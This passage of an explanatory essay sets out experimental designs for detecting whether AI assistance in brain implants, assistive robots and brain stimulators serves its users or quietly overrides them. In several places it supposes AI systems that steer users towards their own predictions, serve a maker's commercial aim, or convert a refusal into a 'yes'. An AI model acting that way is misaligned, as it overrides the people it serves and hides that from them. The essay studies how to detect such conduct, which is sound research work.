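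A cancel button may give people less control than it seems to. When people in Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen clenched their jaws to reject an option, the robot automatically carried out the other one, so they could refuse either option but not both. People also can't object to what they don't notice, so researchers need the other columns too.

### What an average can hide

Here is an invented example. Without AI, a woman with an implant succeeds at 80% of everything she tries to do with it. With AI, she succeeds at 98% of the goals the program expects and 70% of the goals it doesn't. If nine in ten of her goals are expected, her overall success rate with AI is

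0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

The company can truthfully say that its AI raised her success rate from 80% to 95.2%. But whenever she wants something out of the ordinary, she would do better without it. Over 1,000 goals, her failures would look like this:

| | 900 expected goals | 100 unexpected goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without AI | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Failures with AI | 18 | 30 | 48 |

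The loss is also much harder to detect than the gain. Researchers would need about 70 attempts with the AI and 70 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in her average by the usual statistical standard. To have the same chance of detecting the fall on unexpected goals, they would need about 290 such goals in each condition. If they waited for those to come up naturally, they would need 2,900 attempts in each condition. It would be much quicker to give her unusual goals on purpose and report those results separately. An average could still mislead, because her overall success rate with the AI would stay above 80% until nearly two thirds of her goals were unexpected.

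A real experiment with a robotic arm found a loss of this kind, although its 18 participants used a joystick rather than a BCI. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), people tried to grasp an object that stood behind two others. The assistance program's list of possible goals included only the two front objects, so it kept steering towards them. One participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly worse with this help than with none, and they rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they steered alone.

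They could still override the program because the researchers had capped its share of control at 0.8. Pushing against the robot also lowered the program's confidence in its guess, which could give the person back some control. Most of the frustration disappeared when a different version of the program used a camera to find all three objects, so the trouble came from the list of goals, not from assistance itself.

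Designers have other ways to reduce the loss. The copilot in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) doesn't need information about the user's goal, and it intervenes only when it calculates that its help would be valuable. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a study in which 11 people tried tasks that were new to the program, demonstrated each one five times and then tried again. This is a good design for testing an implant because it also measures whether users can teach the program what they want.

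Doing worse on unusual goals doesn't by itself establish a takeover, since the user may be able to resist the program, as these people did. The direction of the errors is a further clue. Suppose that 25 of the invented woman's 30 failures on unexpected goals ended with the outcome the program had predicted, compared with four of her 20 failures without AI. The program would then be pulling her towards its predictions. The open recordings from the UCLA study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, would be a good place to look for this pattern.

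Even a program that serves only its user will tend to make mistakes that match its predictions. A speech decoder may print "soup" when someone wanted "soap" because "soup" was the more likely word. To find out whether a system is serving some other aim, researchers would have to choose cases in which that aim and the user's habits would lead to different results. If a man nearly always orders tea and his assistant's maker earns money from coffee, the mistakes of a program that serves only him should mostly produce tea. If they mostly produce coffee, that is evidence that the program is serving another aim, even if he gets the right drink most of the time.

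### Changing the help and nothing else

The most detailed plan for experiments on AI assistance in BCIs is Aarthy Nagarajan's proposal of September 2026, *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*. It expresses neuroadaptive overfitting, a program's drift away from its user's lasting goals, as two changes that happen together. As the assistance, *a*, adapts to the user,

ΔP(a) > 0 while ΔG(a) < 0

P is a short-term measure, such as speed or how often the user accepts a suggestion. G is something that matters in the long term, such as saying what one means or recovering the use of an arm. For the woman whose implant kept offering "I'm fine", P would be her acceptance rate and G would be whether her doctor found out that she was in pain. Researchers have to choose G before the experiment so that they can't search afterwards for something that got worse.

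Nagarajan adds that the program's behaviour must have changed over repeated use. A program that was too forceful from the start counts only as "over-assistance". The harm must also come from the assistance, not just from a decoder that misread the brain. These conditions make the idea more precise, but they also make it different from takeover. A user may be able to reject everything an overfitted program offers, while an implant that turned a man's refusal of an operation into a "yes" on its first day would have taken over his answer without changing over repeated use.

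To separate the assistance from the decoder, Nagarajan proposes keeping the decoded signals the same and varying only what the AI does with them. Researchers could record a person trying to say a sentence, then process the recording in three ways:

- with the decoder alone
- with the decoder and a program that completes the sentence
- with the decoder and a program that completes the sentence but holds back when the signals are unclear

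Any difference between the three sentences must come from the assistance, because the brain activity was identical. The person could then pick the version closest to what they meant, without knowing which was which.

Replaying recordings works well for text but less well for movement. If the program steers a cursor differently, the person sees it go somewhere else and tries to correct it, so their brain activity changes too. A replayed recording can show what the program would have done at a given moment, but not how the person would have responded. For cursors and robotic arms, researchers would have to switch between kinds of assistance at random during live use.

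Nagarajan also wants researchers to measure the dose of assistance by testing several levels and plotting both the short-term score and the lasting outcome at each. The score might keep rising after the lasting outcome had started to fall, and the level where that fall began would be a sensible limit. Measuring a dose is feasible when a program blends its commands with the user's. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports an experiment with 12 people in which a cursor program's share of control typically rose from about 0.28 to 0.74 during a trial. The screen showed participants the current amount of help and the goal that the program had inferred.

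Help is harder to measure as a dose when its forms differ in kind. Douglas and colleagues' highest level of automation did more of the work than the others, but it also restricted people to meals and action sequences that the designers had set in advance. Someone who wanted to do something else in the kitchen couldn't have, however good the decoder was.

The last part of the plan is controlled withdrawal, in which researchers reduce the assistance and see how much of the user's performance remains. Nagarajan suggests that this could also help find the level beyond which more assistance raises the score without improving what ultimately matters to the user. In rehabilitation, for example, a robot that does most of the work may help a stroke patient finish today's exercises but leave her with less movement in three months, because she puts in less effort and makes fewer of the mistakes people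 learn from.

Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed to detailed control, and doesn't think less assistance is always better. Nagarajan proposes that AI act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and ask for confirmation or hand back control when the intention is unclear or a mistake would be serious. This framework has no results of its own, but experiments could disprove its predictions. One is that more help with unclear brain signals may raise users' scores but also lead them to correct the meaning more often, or make them less willing to call the words theirs. If careful experiments found no such trade-off, there would be much less reason to worry about fluent assistance.

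### Goals the program doesn't know

All these tests need an independent record of what the person wanted. In most experiments the researchers supply it by assigning the goal. At home nobody assigns one, and asking the person afterwards is risky because the result may have influenced the answer. The person could instead record a goal beforehand, somewhere the AI can't see it, and compare it later with what the device did.

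Facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing, provides a precedent from outside neurotechnology. Families and helpers believed that it had revealed unsuspected abilities, and some of the typed messages accused people of sexual abuse. To find out who was writing the messages, investigators used a message-passing test. They gave the typist and the helper either the same information or different information, then asked the typist about it. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) describes an abuse case in which all the answers were right when the two had the same information and nearly all were wrong when they didn't. Most controlled studies had similar results. *Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 position statement from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, calls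 the technique discredited and says that the helpers were writing the messages.

The same test would work for an AI that drafts replies through an implant. Researchers could show the user a photograph of a dog on a beach and give the AI a description of a birthday party. If the user can bring up the dog in the conversation, the implant is conveying the user's thoughts, but if the reply describes the party, the AI has written it. The researchers could then repeat the test without giving the AI a description, which would show how much the user can say when the AI has nothing to guess from.

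Other ways of establishing authorship are weaker. Faure and colleagues fitted motion sensors to a 17-year-old boy and his helper, and found that when she held his hand, his finger usually moved first. They concluded that he was at least a co-author, but moving first doesn't show who chose the letter, because he could have been responding to a cue from her. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both people's style in facilitated writing, but the method couldn't show who supplied the content. Style would be even less informative with an AI trained on a user's old emails, because the AI could imitate the user's style.

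Testing authorship can harm the people being tested. ASAN, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, objected that ASHA's position presumes that no messages produced through facilitated communication are the person's own words, and feared that this could lead to further violations of non-speaking people's right to communicate. The evidence against facilitated communication is strong enough to justify ASHA's conclusion about the technique. But the objection is a good reason to be careful with implants, which use a measurable brain signal and have proved very accurate in some systems. A failed test should count against that way of using the device, but nobody should assume from it that the user has nothing to say.

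Private goals are imperfect evidence, because a person may have come to want what the AI does well. Someone whose assistant has been bad at jokes for a year may have stopped planning to make any, and would then pass every test. Researchers could compare the goals with ones the person recorded before getting the AI. That would reveal a change, but people also change their minds for good reasons.

### Logs, phones and time without the AI

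An implant could log what the decoder produced, what the AI changed and whether the user changed it back. The log would record how often the AI and the user overrode each other, including changes the user never noticed. These counts would be hard to interpret alone. If a user never overrules the AI, the AI may be excellent, the user may have stopped checking, or the override may not work. Researchers could distinguish these cases by having the AI occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes, with the user's agreement beforehand. A user who catches most of the mistakes and can undo them is still in control. A user who misses most of them may be dependent, and one who notices them but can't undo them has a more serious problem.

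To find out whether the implant matters, researchers could have the same person use the same AI through the implant and through a phone or a tablet with an eye tracker. If a chatbot shifts the person's opinions equally in both cases, the chatbot is the cause, and rules for brain implants would leave most of the problem unaddressed. If the effect is larger through the implant, its speed or its access to brain signals may explain the difference. The comparison is fair only if both routes are about equally fast, since people accept mediocre drafts more often when rewriting is slow. The test doesn't work for implants that stimulate the brain, because a phone has no equivalent function.

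Turning the AI off should help to distinguish dependence from help, but only if researchers know how the person would have done if they had never used it. The experiments on AI withdrawal in people without implants were able to use a control group. Such a comparison is much harder for someone with ALS, because the disease gets worse. If he controls his implant less well without AI than he did a year earlier, he may have lost practice, his illness may have progressed or the electrodes may have deteriorated. Regular short sessions without the AI, starting from the first week, would show whether the decline began before he relied on the AI. He would need another way to call for help during these sessions, and nobody should take away his only means of communication for days to answer a research question.

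Brain implants have so few users that large control groups are rarely possible. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing the same person many times with the AI's settings in random order. One user, Casey Harrell, produced more than 180,000 sentences at home, so a single person can supply plenty of data. The results would be good evidence of how a device affects that person, but not of how common the effect is among other users.

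### Testing a stimulator

An implant that treats depression is supposed to change how its user feels and what she wants to do, so a change in her choices isn't by itself evidence of takeover. Researchers first need to know whether the stimulation caused the change. They could turn the stimulation on and off for several weeks at a time, in random order, without telling the patient or the people who interview her. If an urge to give away her savings comes and goes with the stimulation, the stimulation is probably causing it.

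That comparison wouldn't show whether the AI caused the change, because ordinary stimulation might have had the same effect. A third condition could test this by having the device deliver the same average current on a fixed schedule. If her wishes change only when the AI controls the stimulation, its adjustments are the likely cause.

Blinding often fails because a patient whose tremor returns knows that her stimulator is off. The effects of stimulation can also outlast it, so researchers need to wait in each period before interviewing patients. Above all, some people can't safely go without stimulation. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) note in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* that guidelines for Parkinson's disease recommend constant stimulation. For these patients, researchers could compare two settings that both control the symptoms, though this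 might miss an effect that the settings share.

Detecting slower changes requires interviews over months or years. Merner and colleagues followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. Over time, patients wanted less control over their stimulators' settings, although the researchers had expected them to want more. In the 39 complete sets of interviews, the share of patients who gave reasons for wanting no control rose from 54% to 77%. At the same time, patients felt more in control of their lives. Neither change was related to how much their movement had improved.

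These patients had conventional stimulators, and clinicians chose the settings. Many said they trusted the team or were happy with how things were going. If an AI-driven stimulator had produced the same results, critics might well have called them a sign of gradual takeover. A study of AI-driven stimulation would therefore need a comparison group with conventional devices. Without one, researchers could blame the AI for something that also happens without it.

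Researchers would also need to ask the right questions. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that the usual outcome measures don't assess patients' main goals for having the operation. It adds that patients' descriptions of their personality after surgery may be closer to how they remember themselves before the disease. The values someone states just before surgery therefore aren't a neutral baseline, because years of illness may already have changed them. Relatives who knew the patient before the illness can help describe what the patient was like then. For *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, researchers interviewed six people with severe depression and five caregivers before implantation, and again nine months after stimulation began. However, relatives' accounts may reflect their own preferences, such as wanting the patient to argue less.

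The hardest result to interpret is a change that the patient welcomes. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* considers a patient who asks doctors, before treatment, to remove the device if her personality changes drastically. Her personality does change, but she wants to keep the device. The article argues that removing it would be far too intrusive when "only" her personality has changed. That seems right, since she would have to undergo the operation. But her earlier request is a good reason to try a lower setting, if that is safe, and ask her again whether she wants to keep it.
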